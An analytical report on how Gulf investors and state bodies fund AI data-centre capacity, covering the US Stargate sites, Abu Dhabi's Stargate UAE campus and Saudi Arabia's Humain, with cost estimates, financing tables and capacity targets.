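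Six months after the Stargate announcement, MGX and Oracle had still made no concrete investment promises, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Decoder. By September, OpenAI was using the Stargate name for almost all its work on chips and data centres, including projects begun before the announcement (Cyprus Mail, 2025).

The original joint venture seems to have made no progress. By early 2026 it had hired no staff and was developing no data centres, according to three people involved, cited in The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*. OpenAI tried to build its own sites, but lenders wouldn't finance such large projects for a company with heavy losses, so it made separate agreements with Oracle and SoftBank. No payment by MGX into the joint venture is publicly known, and the venture would have needed little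 money without staff or sites.

The campuses are going ahead. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) describes seven US sites as of April, with more than 9 GW planned, counting all the power each site uses. It doesn't name MGX as a developer or hardware owner at any of them. The last column of the table adds the Gulf investors known to own part of a site's developer.

| Site | Planned capacity, GW | Developer | Hardware owner | Gulf shareholder in the developer |
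|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 (0.6 running in April 2026) | Crusoe | Oracle | Mubadala Capital |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Vantage | Oracle | MGX |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | STACK Infrastructure | Oracle | None known |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | SB Energy | SoftBank | None known |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Vantage | Oracle | MGX |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Related Digital | Oracle | None known |
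| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 | SoftBank and Foxconn | SoftBank | None known |

Gulf investors own stakes in the developers of three sites that total 4.5 GW, nearly half the planned capacity. MGX is connected to two of those sites through its fund's investment in Vantage, not through its role as a Stargate partner. The fund's money may have gone to other Vantage projects or to an earlier shareholder instead. Oracle owns the hardware at all three sites, so the developers' shareholders aren't paying for the chips.

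The known investors at Milam County are different. SoftBank and OpenAI put $1 billion into SB Energy, and the investment firm Ares provided $800 million, according to OpenAI (2026). OpenAI also signed a lease for 1.2 GW at the site.

MGX probably helps pay for these campuses indirectly, as a shareholder in OpenAI, but nobody outside the company could trace its money to a particular building in Texas.

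### Mubadala's stakes in Crusoe and Aligned

Abu Dhabi has a clearer link to the Abilene campus through Mubadala's investment in Crusoe. Mubadala's asset-management arm, Mubadala Capital, took part in a $350 million funding round for Crusoe in 2022, according to Arabian Business' *Mubadala Capital co-leads $1.375bn Series E funding of AI infrastructure company Crusoe*. In October 2025, it co-led a $1.375 billion round with Valor Equity Partners that valued Crusoe at more than $10 billion (Crusoe, 2025). Nvidia, Fidelity and Founders Fund also invested, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Partner Crusoe Valued at $10 Billion in New Funding Round* (2025). Mubadala Capital's contribution isn't public, and because it is an asset manager, some of the money may have come from outside clients.

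Crusoe was raising new capital in 2025, so the money went to a company that builds campuses, but it did not necessarily pay for Abilene. Construction there had started more than a year earlier, in the spring of 2024, and Crusoe also runs a cloud business that needs capital. The round was also small compared with the debt involved. Fortune (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl had taken out $28 billion in loans, about 20 times what Crusoe raised from all its investors in that round.

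Owning shares in a developer partly protects an investor if a tenant changes its plans. OpenAI planned to expand at Abilene to 2.1 GW but then decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took the neighbouring site. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* projects that the Microsoft site will have 672 MW of power for computing equipment by late 2027, at a capital cost of $25.5 billion. Microsoft owns the chips, so Crusoe's investors will be exposed mainly to the building and its power supply.

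Mubadala had also invested in Aligned before MGX did. According to Aligned Data Centers, Mubadala became a minority partner alongside Macquarie in August 2023, when Aligned expected its sites to reach more than 2.5 GW at full size. In 2026, a group that included MGX, which Mubadala had co-founded, bought all of Aligned's equity. If Mubadala still had its stake, some of Abu Dhabi's money would have gone back to Abu Dhabi, and adding Mubadala's investment to MGX's would overstate how much new capital the emirate had put into American data centres.

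### New capacity or existing assets?

| Case | Gulf investor | Status of the money | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, purchase in 2026 | MGX and KIA | Paid; Gulf share unknown | An existing company, including its unbuilt sites |
| Aligned, further $5 billion | MGX and its partners | Committed | New capacity |
| Aligned, minority stake in 2023 | Mubadala | Paid; amount unknown | Unclear whether new or existing shares |
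| Stargate joint venture | MGX | Announced; no known payment | No identifiable site |
| Vantage | MGX | Invested; amount unknown | Unclear whether new or existing shares |
| Crusoe, 2025 round | Mubadala Capital | Invested; Gulf share unknown | New capital for a developer, but no identifiable site |

The clearest cases of money for new capacity are Crusoe's 2025 round and the $5 billion for Aligned. Together they total about $6.4 billion, including money from non-Gulf investors. The purchase of Aligned as an existing business was worth about six times that amount.

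The purchase of Aligned may still lead to more construction. Developers are more willing to start a campus if they expect to find a buyer for it later, and Macquarie's investors now have cash that they could put into new sites, though they could instead spend it on airports or toll roads. The new owners may also expand Aligned faster than Macquarie would have, and the extra $5 billion is some evidence that they intend to. But Aligned grew from 85 MW to dozens of campuses under Macquarie, so it would be wrong to credit Gulf investors with everything it builds from now on.

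Spending $40 billion on an existing company adds far less computing than spending it on new campuses. This difference will matter for the UAE's promise to invest in American AI infrastructure in step with construction at home. AIP's next deal may add no American capacity. *MGX looks for data center assets in the Asia Pacific* (Warner, 2026) reports that in September 2026 AIP and the Australian investor IFM were in exclusive talks to buy STACK's Asia-Pacific data centres, which are in Australia, Japan and Malaysia, from Blue Owl for as much as $25 billion.

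## Who pays for the AI campus in Abu Dhabi?

At home, Abu Dhabi is building a campus instead of buying into a developer. On 15 May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the UAE and the United States announced plans for 5 GW of data centres on ten square miles of the emirate. G42 would build the campus and American companies would help operate it, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Only large American cloud companies and approved cloud providers could use the campus's computing capacity.

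A week later G42 and five foreign companies announced Stargate UAE, the 1 GW first part of the campus. They planned to open 200 MW of it in 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*. Both figures appear to count only power for computing equipment. The analysis firm TrendForce, cited in Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025), estimated that a rack of 72 GB300 chips draws about 140 kW. At that rate, 200 MW would power about 100,000 chips, with almost nothing left for cooling.

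The roles in the table come mainly from the companies' joint press release, as summarised in Middle East AI News' *Tech leaders unite to build Stargate UAE AI hub*.

| Party | Role in Stargate UAE | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | Leads the project | The buildings, and probably the chips |
| Khazna, G42's data-centre company | Develops the site | Part of the construction, but its share is undisclosed |
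| OpenAI | Operates the site with Oracle; probably the main user | Undisclosed |
| Oracle | Operates the site with OpenAI | Undisclosed |
| Nvidia | Sells the chips | No known contribution |
| Cisco | Provides security and networking equipment | No known contribution |
| SoftBank | "Strategic partner" | No known contribution |

### Who builds, borrows and rents

G42 agreed to fund the buildings, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025). Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as the user. If that is right, Abu Dhabi is paying for much more here than Gulf investors do at the American Stargate sites, where Oracle or SoftBank owns the hardware.

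The partners gave no cost when they announced the project. Epoch AI estimates $7.6 billion for the first 200 MW and $37.9 billion for the full gigawatt. A Reuters report, published by The Straits Times as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), gives $30 billion. A marketing release, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), gives only $10 billion, which is plausible for construction alone but could not also cover the chips.

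If computing hardware makes up about two-thirds of the cost, as in Epoch AI's general estimate, the hardware for the first 200 MW would cost about $5.2 billion and everything else $2.4 billion. Hardware for the full gigawatt would cost about $26 billion, as much as Mubadala invested in all industries in the first nine months of 2026.

No financing plan for the project is publicly known. The closest is a ten-year, $2.62 billion loan to Khazna from two local banks, Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank and First Abu Dhabi Bank. EnterpriseAM's *Khazna Data Centers lines up USD 2.62 bn in debt* reports that the loan will fund expansion in the UAE and abroad, including new sites in Abu Dhabi, Dubai and Ajman, so Stargate UAE may get only part of it or none. Even the whole loan would cover little more than the cost of the first phase, excluding chips.

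The loan is also weak evidence that an independent lender would back the project. Sheikh Tahnoon, who controls G42, also has influence over First Abu Dhabi Bank. Lenders turned OpenAI down when it wanted to build its own sites in the United States, but banks in Abu Dhabi can look to G42 and the state behind it for repayment.

Some of the money may come from outside the emirate. Khazna's backers include G42, MGX and the American private equity firm Silver Lake, according to BTW Media's *Khazna data centre financing secures $2.62bn for expansion*. MGX's foreign investors may therefore own a small part of the buildings.

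OpenAI's announcement doesn't include the rent, the length of the lease or who owns the land, although Chavez describes G42 as the site's owner. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of capacity in the United States costs $8.5 billion a year. At that rate, the first 200 MW would have to earn about $1.7 billion a year to cover its costs. A lease of 10 to 15 years, which is normal for large American tenants, would protect G42 well. A five-year lease might cover the cost of the chips, but G42 would then have to find another tenant for the buildings, and the limits on who may use the campus would make that harder.

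Part of OpenAI's rent could also come from Abu Dhabi itself. MGX is already a shareholder in OpenAI, and *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (The National, 2026) reports that the emirate signed agreements in November 2026 to use the company's products in those two areas. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) adds that regional funds were reportedly discussing joining a new financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. Rent that OpenAI paid out of that money would be real income for G42, but the emirate would partly be paying itself.

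Even less is known about who will fund the other 4 GW of the campus. At Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt, all 5 GW would cost about $190 billion, well above the $119 billion that the seven largest Gulf funds invested worldwide in 2025. G42 was in advanced talks about the campus with Google, Microsoft and the chip companies AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025), but banks can't lend on the basis of talks alone. The UAE has also agreed to fund American AI infrastructure at least as large as what it builds at home.

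### Microsoft as a paying customer

In Microsoft's dealings with G42, by contrast, the American customer brings money to the Gulf. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025), in *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, describe Microsoft, already a shareholder in G42, as its biggest customer and expected it to get first access to computing on the new chips.

Microsoft paid for its shares once but pays for computing every year, and it would normally book the computing payments as an operating cost. Microsoft's profits also make it a much safer anchor tenant than OpenAI, so G42 needs less state support to build for it.

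### No megawatts running by late November

In its entry for Stargate UAE, updated on 23 November 2026, Epoch AI lists no operating capacity and projects that the first 200 MW will open in December.

The target date for completing the first phase of Stargate UAE has slipped once. In December 2025, Mubadala's chief, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, said it would be ready in the third quarter of 2026 (Kamel, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*, 2025). More than 5,000 people were then working on the site. By June 2026, the target was the end of the year (TradeArabia, *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi*, 2026). In late October, G42 still expected to open it in 2026 but gave no date (EconoTimes, *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*, 2026).

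The latest satellite image behind Epoch AI's forecast dates from November 2025, three months before the war between Iran and the United States and Israel began. It shows two partly built data centres and no clear sign of others. Epoch AI judged their progress by comparing them with a similar building in Ajman, which was more than a year late. Work in Abu Dhabi continued during the war after the companies took steps to protect their workers, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a report in the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية. Even so, an opening in early 2027 would not be very surprising.

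The date for the full gigawatt is more speculative. The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025) reports that in October 2025 G42 expected to finish in three years, which would mean late 2028. Epoch AI's median estimate is January 2028, but it assumes that work on eight more buildings began over several months from about December 2025, which no published images confirm.

The planned 5 GW may no longer be built on a single campus. Four of the people who spoke to Reuters in September said the later data centres would probably be spread across the UAE to make them harder to attack. The first phase is to stay where it is, with extra protection. G42 told Reuters that work was going ahead as planned. Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a final decision.

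### Does it make sense to build there?

Patel and colleagues argue that the Gulf has plenty of energy and cheap capital just as American power grids reach their limits. Cheap power has a fairly small effect on the total cost, however. The table shows how much several changes would affect the cost of owning and running a site with 1 GW of computing equipment, which is about $8.5 billion a year in the United States. The calculations use Epoch AI's construction estimate of $37.9 billion and assume that the chips stay useful for five years and run at full load.

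| Change | Effect on cost |
|---|---|
| Electricity is 1 cent per kWh cheaper | Saves $0.1bn a year |
| Finance is 1 percentage point cheaper | Saves $0.38bn a year at first |
| War insurance costs 1% of the site's value | Adds $0.38bn a year |
| All the chips sit idle for a month | Wastes $0.43bn of their useful life |

Paying 4 cents less per kilowatt-hour for electricity than in America would therefore cut the yearly cost by only about 5%, while lowering the cost of capital by 3 percentage points would cut it by about 13%. But if capital is cheap because Abu Dhabi accepts a lower return than a private investor would, the emirate is in effect subsidising its American tenants.

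#### Power and cooling

Getting power quickly is worth more than getting it cheaply. American developers can wait years for a grid connection. In Abu Dhabi, workers began clearing land in June 2025, so opening 200 MW in December 2026 would take 18 months. That isn't obviously faster than the best American sites. At Abilene, construction began in spring 2024 and 600 MW was running two years later. Abu Dhabi's advantage, if it has one, is that a state-backed project may be able to skip the wait before construction starts.

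IT Business Net assumes that, even in the desert climate, cooling and other overheads would add only 18% to the electricity used by the computing equipment, slightly less than the 20% in Van Nieuwerburgh's American example. The 18% is a design figure for the whole year, and cooling will need more power on hot days.

Supplying the campus with electricity will be harder than cooling it. On the same assumption, Stargate UAE would use 10.3 terawatt-hours a year at full load, about 6% of the country's 2025 demand. The full 5 GW campus would use about 30%. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) puts the campus's share at a quarter, which matches the calculation if the 5 GW already includes cooling. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects all the UAE's data centres to use only about 6 terawatt-hours in 2030, so its forecast can't include Stargate UAE running near full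 load.

The campus is to use nuclear, solar and gas power. Solar panels generate nothing at night, and in August homes and offices still need a lot of air conditioning then, so Abu Dhabi will need batteries or enough nuclear and gas capacity to power the campus and the air conditioning at the same time.

#### War risk and late chips

The war has weakened the argument that the Gulf is a safe place for expensive equipment. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops. According to Reuters, officials are considering interceptors, blast-resistant concrete, backup power and underground halls, all of which would add to the cost.

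Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war damage, so the owner must buy separate cover or carry the risk itself. If that cover cost 1% of the site's value each year, it would cancel out a saving of nearly 4 cents per kilowatt-hour on electricity. A state-linked owner can go without it, but Abu Dhabi would then bear any loss, perhaps while a war was also cutting its oil income.

Chip supply has been the other main uncertainty. By the end of 2025 Washington had authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, about a third of what the first phase needs, and it did not let the UAE buy in bulk until July 2026, according to ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026). The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, warned that such delays reduce returns because chips are most valuable before the next generation arrives. A late permit also leaves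 the owner with finished buildings that earn nothing.

Building late has one advantage, because newer chips do more computing with the same power. Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt to provide eight times as much computing as the first 200 MW with only five times the power.

### Training models or serving users?

The campus's backers mostly describe it as a place to run finished models for people in the region. The Commerce Department stresses that nearly half the world's population lives within 2,000 miles of it. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said Stargate UAE could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models. OpenAI's agreements with the emirate provide some demand for the campus, but G42 named no overseas customers in the announcement that EconoTimes reviewed.

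Being close to users is only a modest advantage. Light covers about 200 km of optical fibre in a millisecond, so a request from about 3,200 km away and its reply would spend at least 32 milliseconds in transit. Sending the request from India to the eastern United States instead would add roughly a tenth of a second. That delay matters for live speech or for controlling machines, but someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot to finish a long answer would barely notice it. Local laws that require data to stay nearby, or government customers that want it to, may be a stronger reason to serve the region from Abu Dhabi.

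The GB300 chips can train models as well as run them, and Patel and colleagues expect the campus to do both. But the first phase is small for frontier training. It would draw about 236 MW including cooling, well under half of the capacity already running at Abilene in April 2026. The full gigawatt would be comparable to a single American Stargate site. Spreading the remaining 4 GW across the country would make it harder to use all that capacity for one training run, because the machines would have to exchange huge amounts of data over long distances.

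Stargate UAE could still support training indirectly. If OpenAI served Asian and African users from Abu Dhabi, it could use the American machines that now serve them for training. How much the campus adds to the world's total computing capacity depends on whether chips or power is the bottleneck. If it is chips, the campus mainly changes their location, since they would otherwise have been used elsewhere. But if power is the bottleneck, as Kohli and colleagues believe it is in the United States, the campus lets OpenAI use chips that might otherwise have sat idle for lack of electricity.

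The risk of war is another reason to use the campus for serving users rather than training models. If an attack shut the site, OpenAI could send users' requests to data centres elsewhere, though service would be slower for a while. A training run that needed the whole cluster for months would have to stop, and OpenAI would need to find another cluster of the same size to finish it.

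## What can Saudi Arabia fund through PIF, Humain and Aramco?

Humain, which PIF launched in May 2025, builds data centres, rents out computing, develops Arabic language models and buys shares in foreign AI developers. Saudi Arabia thus uses one company for both building and investing, while Abu Dhabi divides those jobs between G42, which builds, and MGX, which invests.

On 1 November 2026, PIF and the state oil company, Aramco, announced that Aramco had acquired 49% of Humain, leaving PIF with 51%, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Aramco Acquires 49% Stake in HUMAIN* (2026). Aramco is paying Humain itself, so the money is new capital for the company. Aramco is contributing 9.9 billion riyals ($2.6 billion) in cash during 2026, according to the press release reproduced in Abdel Azim's *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (2026). It is also contributing AI,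 computing and digital assets, but the release does not give their value. If the cash alone had bought the 49%, all of Humain would be worth about $5.4 billion, but the assets make the true figure higher.

At Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of $41 billion per gigawatt, $2.6 billion would pay for about 65 MW of AI computing. If lenders supplied 70% of the cost, the same sum would support about 210 MW. The deal keeps Humain wholly owned by the Saudi state and companies it controls. It spreads the cost across two state balance sheets but doesn't test whether a private investor would pay for the same shares.

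### 1.9 or 3 gigawatts by 2030?

In September 2026, Humain was aiming for 1.9 GW of computing capacity by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034, according to Hancock (2026) in *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment*. Less than two months later, the press release on the Aramco deal gave a 2030 target of 3 GW, without explaining the increase.

A different way of measuring power can't explain the whole gap between 1.9 GW and 3 GW. If the 1.9 GW covered only computing equipment, adding a fifth for cooling and other overheads would bring it to about 2.3 GW. Humain may have added Aramco's computing assets and sites to its plans, or it may have become more ambitious. The 3 GW figure comes from the release's general description of Humain, while the passage on what the deal will achieve mentions data-centre capacity by 2030 without giving a number. The lower target is therefore safer to plan around.

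At $41 billion per gigawatt, the 1.9 GW target would cost about $78 billion and the 3 GW target about $123 billion. Hancock cites a much lower estimate for the whole kingdom from the advisory firm Alvarez & Marsal, of up to $42 billion by 2030 if about half of the announced capacity gets built. That total includes $32 billion of debt. It would pay for only about 1 GW including chips, so the firm may be assuming that tenants will buy much of the computing equipment.

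#### What is running now

Humain's working capacity is a small fraction of either target. The official total for all Saudi data centres, regardless of type or owner, was 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 MW in 2021. Humain plans to expand its Nvidia-based AI cloud to 35.1 MW by 2027, according to Sharikat Mubasher's *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA powered AI cloud in Saudi Arabia* (2026). That would be less than 2% of the 1.9 GW target.

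Humain also has a system of AMD chips serving customers, though Fierce Network's *HUMAIN taps AMD, Cisco and Together AI* doesn't give its power. A third system uses Qualcomm chips. Humain planned 200 MW of these for 2026 and was installing the first 1,024, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN deploys 1,024 Qualcomm AI 100 accelerators*. Those 1,024 chips would draw only about 1 MW, even if each chip and its share of the server used a kilowatt.

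In August 2025, Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, expected to open data centres in Riyadh and Dammam in the second quarter of 2026, each with up to 100 MW, according to Reuters' *Saudi's Humain to launch data centers with US chips in early 2026* (2025). The modest plans for the cloud suggest that the sites opened late or hold far fewer chips than they have room for.

#### What is under construction or planned

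| Project | Capacity, MW | Stage | Expected to open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riyadh and Dammam | Up to 200 in total | Under construction in August 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 (original target) |
| Nvidia expansion, first phase | 14 | Planned | From the fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Nvidia expansion, second phase | 70 | Awaiting final agreements in October 2026 | June to August 2027 |
| AMD and Cisco venture, next phase | Up to 250 | Planned | From the second half of 2027 |
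| Oxagon, first phase with Humain | 100 | Under construction since about September 2026 | 2028 |
| Al-Saad, Riyadh | 100, with an option for 200 | Out to tender in October 2026 | No date known |
| 6 GW campus | 6,000 | Contractor chosen for infrastructure | No date known |

Humain and the developer DataVolt have begun building the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW data centre campus in Oxagon, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). Oxagon is an industrial area in NEOM, the new city planned on the Red Sea coast. *HUMAIN与DataVolt扩大合作，启动沙特AI数据中心建设* (2026), a Chinese business report from Jiemian News, gives an opening date.

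The Al-Saad contract would cost an estimated $1 billion, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). That is $10 billion per gigawatt, which is within Kohli and colleagues' range for construction without chips. The 6 GW campus in the table is still at an early stage. MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) reports that Humain has chosen a contractor on an "early contractor involvement" basis, which means the contractor helps with the design before the two sides settle the full terms of construction. The arrangement does not commit Humain to building 6 GW.

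The projects with dates add up to at most 634 MW by the end of 2028, a third of the lower target for 2030. Some of them may overlap, because the Nvidia chips could go into the Riyadh or Dammam buildings. Humain told Bloomberg that the war with Iran had not delayed its plans. To reach the lower target, it would need to open twice as much capacity in 2029 and 2030 as in all the years before.

Adding up announcements can overstate the pipeline, because a chip supplier, a builder and a customer may each announce the same data centre. Humain's venture with AMD and Cisco is to provide 1 GW by 2030, and its venture with the telecoms company center3 another 1 GW. The video start-up Luma AI is to be the main customer of Project Halo, a cluster that could reach 2 GW. But EnterpriseAM reports that the first 100 MW for Luma will come from the AMD venture, so adding Halo's capacity to that venture's would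 count at least some of it twice.

### Power first, chips later

On 8 November 2026 Humain signed two loan agreements with the National Infrastructure Fund, or Infra. Infra is a state lender supervised by another state body, the National Development Fund, as Zawya explains, so this is public money too. CairoScene's *Saudi Arabia's Infra & HUMAIN Sign $667 Million AI Financing Deals* (2026) gives the terms:

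| Loan | Maximum, $m | Capacity supported, MW of computing equipment | Loan per MW, $m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 293.3 | About 25 | 11.7 |
| Substations, power lines and grid connections | 373.3 | Up to 1,000 | 0.37 |

The chip loan probably won't pay for all the equipment. Epoch AI estimates that hardware costs $30 billion per gigawatt, which implies about $750 million for 25 MW. The loan would cover roughly 40% of that, so Humain would have to find about $450 million elsewhere, perhaps from Aramco's cash or from customers who pay in advance. It would need less if it bought cheaper chips than Epoch AI assumes.

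The grid loan supports 40 times as much capacity as the chip loan. Grid works take a long time, and no chip can run until they are finished. They also cost much less than the chips. The $373 million loan may cover only part of the grid works, but it is less than 1% of what a gigawatt costs with chips. Building the connection early lets Humain wait for customers before buying most of the chips, which lose value quickly while idle.

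This means that power comes first, but not that it is Saudi Arabia's tightest constraint. Equipping the whole gigawatt on the terms of the chip loan would take $11.7 billion of loans and roughly another $18 billion from other sources. Humain would also need US permission to import the chips. The harder constraints are therefore likely to come after the substations are finished. Infra's choice of what to finance is also weak evidence of what is scarce, because an infrastructure lender would prefer substations anyway. A factory could use the power if AI tenants never came, whereas AI chips have few other buyers in the kingdom.

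The loans also show that an earlier announcement would have paid for little of the capacity it covered. In January Infra (2026) and Humain announced a non-binding framework of up to $1.2 billion for as much as 250 MW. Infra has committed $667 million of that through the November loans, but the chip loan covers only a tenth of the 250 MW. If Infra lent the remaining $533 million for chips at the same rate per megawatt, it would help equip another 45 MW. Equipping all 250 MW would need more money from Infra or from other lenders. The amounts of both loans are maximums, and Humain may not yet have drawn any of the money.

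### Looking for outside money

Kurt Davis of Alvarez & Marsal, quoted by Hancock, says PIF has told its companies to draw less on the state. Apart from the purchase of Electronic Arts, PIF invested only about $7 billion in 2025. Even if PIF spent a similar sum on Humain every year until 2030, the total would cover less than half the cost of 1.9 GW.

Humain has therefore approached banks, funds and foreign developers. In May 2026 Maccioni reported that it had hired Goldman Sachs to advise on a financing package of at least 20 billion riyals ($5.3 billion). Ismail (2026) reports in *Goldman Sachs to arrange $5.3bn financing for Humain’s data centers* that the money would go towards 2 GW of data centres and chips, mostly near Riyadh. Two gigawatts would cost about $82 billion with chips, so $5.3 billion would cover about 6% of the total.

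Humain is also seeking $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors for a data-centre fund, Hancock reports. Its earlier partnership with AirTrunk, a data-centre company owned by Blackstone and Canada's public pension investor, began with a planned investment of about $3 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Blackstone, Riyadh’s Humain Ink $3 Billion Data Center Deal* (2025).

| Source | Amount, $bn | Status |
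|---|---|---|
| Aramco | 2.6 in cash | Committed for 2026 |
| Infra | Up to 0.67 | Committed; amount paid unknown |
| Package advised by Goldman Sachs | At least 5.3 | Sought since May 2026 |
| Data-centre fund | 2.5 | Sought since about September 2026 |
| AirTrunk partnership | About 3 | Announced in October 2025 |
| Stock market listing | Unknown | Planned by 2029 |

If all of this money arrived and none of it overlapped, it would total about $14 billion. That would pay for roughly a third of a gigawatt of data centre capacity including chips, or just over 1 GW of buildings, cooling and power alone. Only $3.3 billion of it is committed, all by Saudi state bodies. PIF's own spending on Humain would add to the total, as would any further borrowing against the equity, though lenders would want to see tenants first.

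The listing could raise much more. In October 2025 Amin spoke of selling shares in Riyadh and New York within three to four years, according to EnterpriseAM, and he has since begun assembling a team to prepare. But Humain has not set a firm date or size for the listing, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026).

Davis sees advantages in a listing, which would give Humain capital that it never has to repay and audited accounts that could make its debt cheaper. His concern is that if Humain lists in 2029, the public would be investing halfway through construction, with most of the spending still to come. Money raised in 2029 would also arrive too late for most of the data centres that have to open by the end of 2030 to meet the target, because the first phase at Oxagon will take between one and a half and two and a half years to build.

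Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates suspects Humain has another motive for seeking outside investors. He told Hancock that foreign capital would help prepare it for the kind of chip access Washington has given G42. If he is right, Humain might accept an American investor even on worse terms than Aramco or Infra would offer.

### Is the demand contracted or hoped for?

In October 2026 Humain announced an expansion of its work with Nvidia by up to 84 MW, or about 27,000 chips. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that 50 MW would go to an unnamed US customer. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reported that the customer would get its chips by June 2027, and that Humain's own cloud would get another 20 MW of the same generation of chips a month or two later. Both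 projects still depended on final agreements.

The expansion's 27,000 chips would be less than 5% of Humain's November 2025 plan with Nvidia for up to 600,000 chips over three years in Saudi Arabia and the United States. Humain didn't make clear when it announced the expansion whether the 27,000 count towards that total. But the expansion is more informative than the larger plan because it has delivery dates and a customer for more than half of the capacity.

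Humain has named several other customers:

| Customer | Capacity | What is known about the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | At least 500 MW | Framework agreement; Humain is also an investor |
| Amazon Web Services | Up to 150,000 chips | Partnership |
| Together AI | 250 MW | Partnership that includes a new data centre |
| Luma AI | 100 MW at first | Named as anchor customer; Humain is also an investor |
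| Nebius | Up to 50 MW | Preliminary framework |
| Unnamed US customer | 50 MW | Awaiting final agreements in October 2026 |
| Adobe | Unknown | First customer for the Qualcomm system |
| Aramco | Unknown | Plans to use Humain's services; owns 49% |

If the chips for Amazon drew as much power as Nvidia's GB300s, they would need about 300 MW. The capacity in the table would then total roughly 1.25 GW, two-thirds of the lower target for 2030. Humain has customers, on paper, for far more capacity than it has the money to build.

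However, few of these agreements would satisfy a lender. None of the customers in the table has publicly confirmed signing the kind of long lease that banks lend against. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN secures $1.2 billion AI infrastructure financing* describes the xAI deal as a framework agreement. Nebius, an AI cloud company, has signed only a preliminary agreement for half of Oxagon's first phase, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*. These two customers and the unnamed American one account for 600 MW, nearly half the total.

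Amazon would be the best anchor tenant because it is by far the safest borrower on the list. But Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership* (2025) describes an agreement under which Humain will also help organisations adopt Amazon's cloud services. Humain may therefore have to find some of the customers for the chips itself.

Together AI, an American company that rents out computing and runs AI models for developers, is a more speculative case. The partners expect more than $5 billion in annualised revenue in the first year. Owning and running 250 MW would cost about $2.1 billion a year at Epoch AI's American rate, so they expect revenue of well over twice their costs. That might be possible if the revenue includes everything Together AI's users pay, but Humain would then receive only part of it. The forecast also depends on users filling the data centre almost immediately.

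Saudi users alone are unlikely to need this much computing. According to Alvarez & Marsal, the kingdom has 12 watts of data-centre capacity per person, compared with about 50 in the UAE and the United States. Matching them would bring the national total to about 1.9 GW, which happens to be Humain's target. But that total would include ordinary business computing and other companies' sites, and 467 MW of it already exists. Humain therefore needs foreign customers, whose willingness to commit may depend on the war. Iranian attacks have already forced Amazon to move work out of its data centres in other Gulf countries.

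### Investing in the customers

Humain has also tried to create demand by investing in companies that could become tenants. Its best-known stake is in xAI. In February 2026 Humain announced that it had invested $3 billion in xAI's Series E funding round, which is more cash than Aramco is now paying into Humain. The stake became SpaceX shares after xAI and SpaceX merged.

A $3 billion stake would cover only about eight and a half months of xAI's planned 500 MW of computing in Saudi Arabia, which would cost about $4.25 billion a year at Epoch AI's American rate. SpaceX would have to pay for the rest. It already leases out computing capacity of its own, so it may need a Saudi data centre less than xAI did when signing the framework.

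Luma AI depends much more on its investors. Humain led a $900 million funding round that valued the company at $4 billion, and AMD, which will supply the chips, also took part. Running Luma's first 100 MW would cost about $850 million a year, nearly as much as the whole round raised. Unless its revenue grows very quickly, Luma would pay for the data centre largely with money from the companies building it.

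Humain plans to do this on a larger scale through a venture fund of $10 billion or more, which Amin said could launch by the end of 2026. According to Hancock, Amin also said Humain would invest only in companies that commit to doing some of their computing in Saudi data centres or to employing people in the kingdom. Soliman describes this as industrial policy in the form of a venture fund.

The condition gives Humain some evidence of demand to show lenders, which ordinary shares would not, but a company can meet it by hiring staff in Riyadh without renting any computing. Even if the companies spent the whole $10 billion on Saudi computing, they would fill only about 235 MW for five years, an eighth of the 1.9 GW target. The condition may also put off the strongest companies, which can raise money from investors who don't mind where they run their models. Those that accept may have the fewest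 other offers, which would make them riskier tenants.

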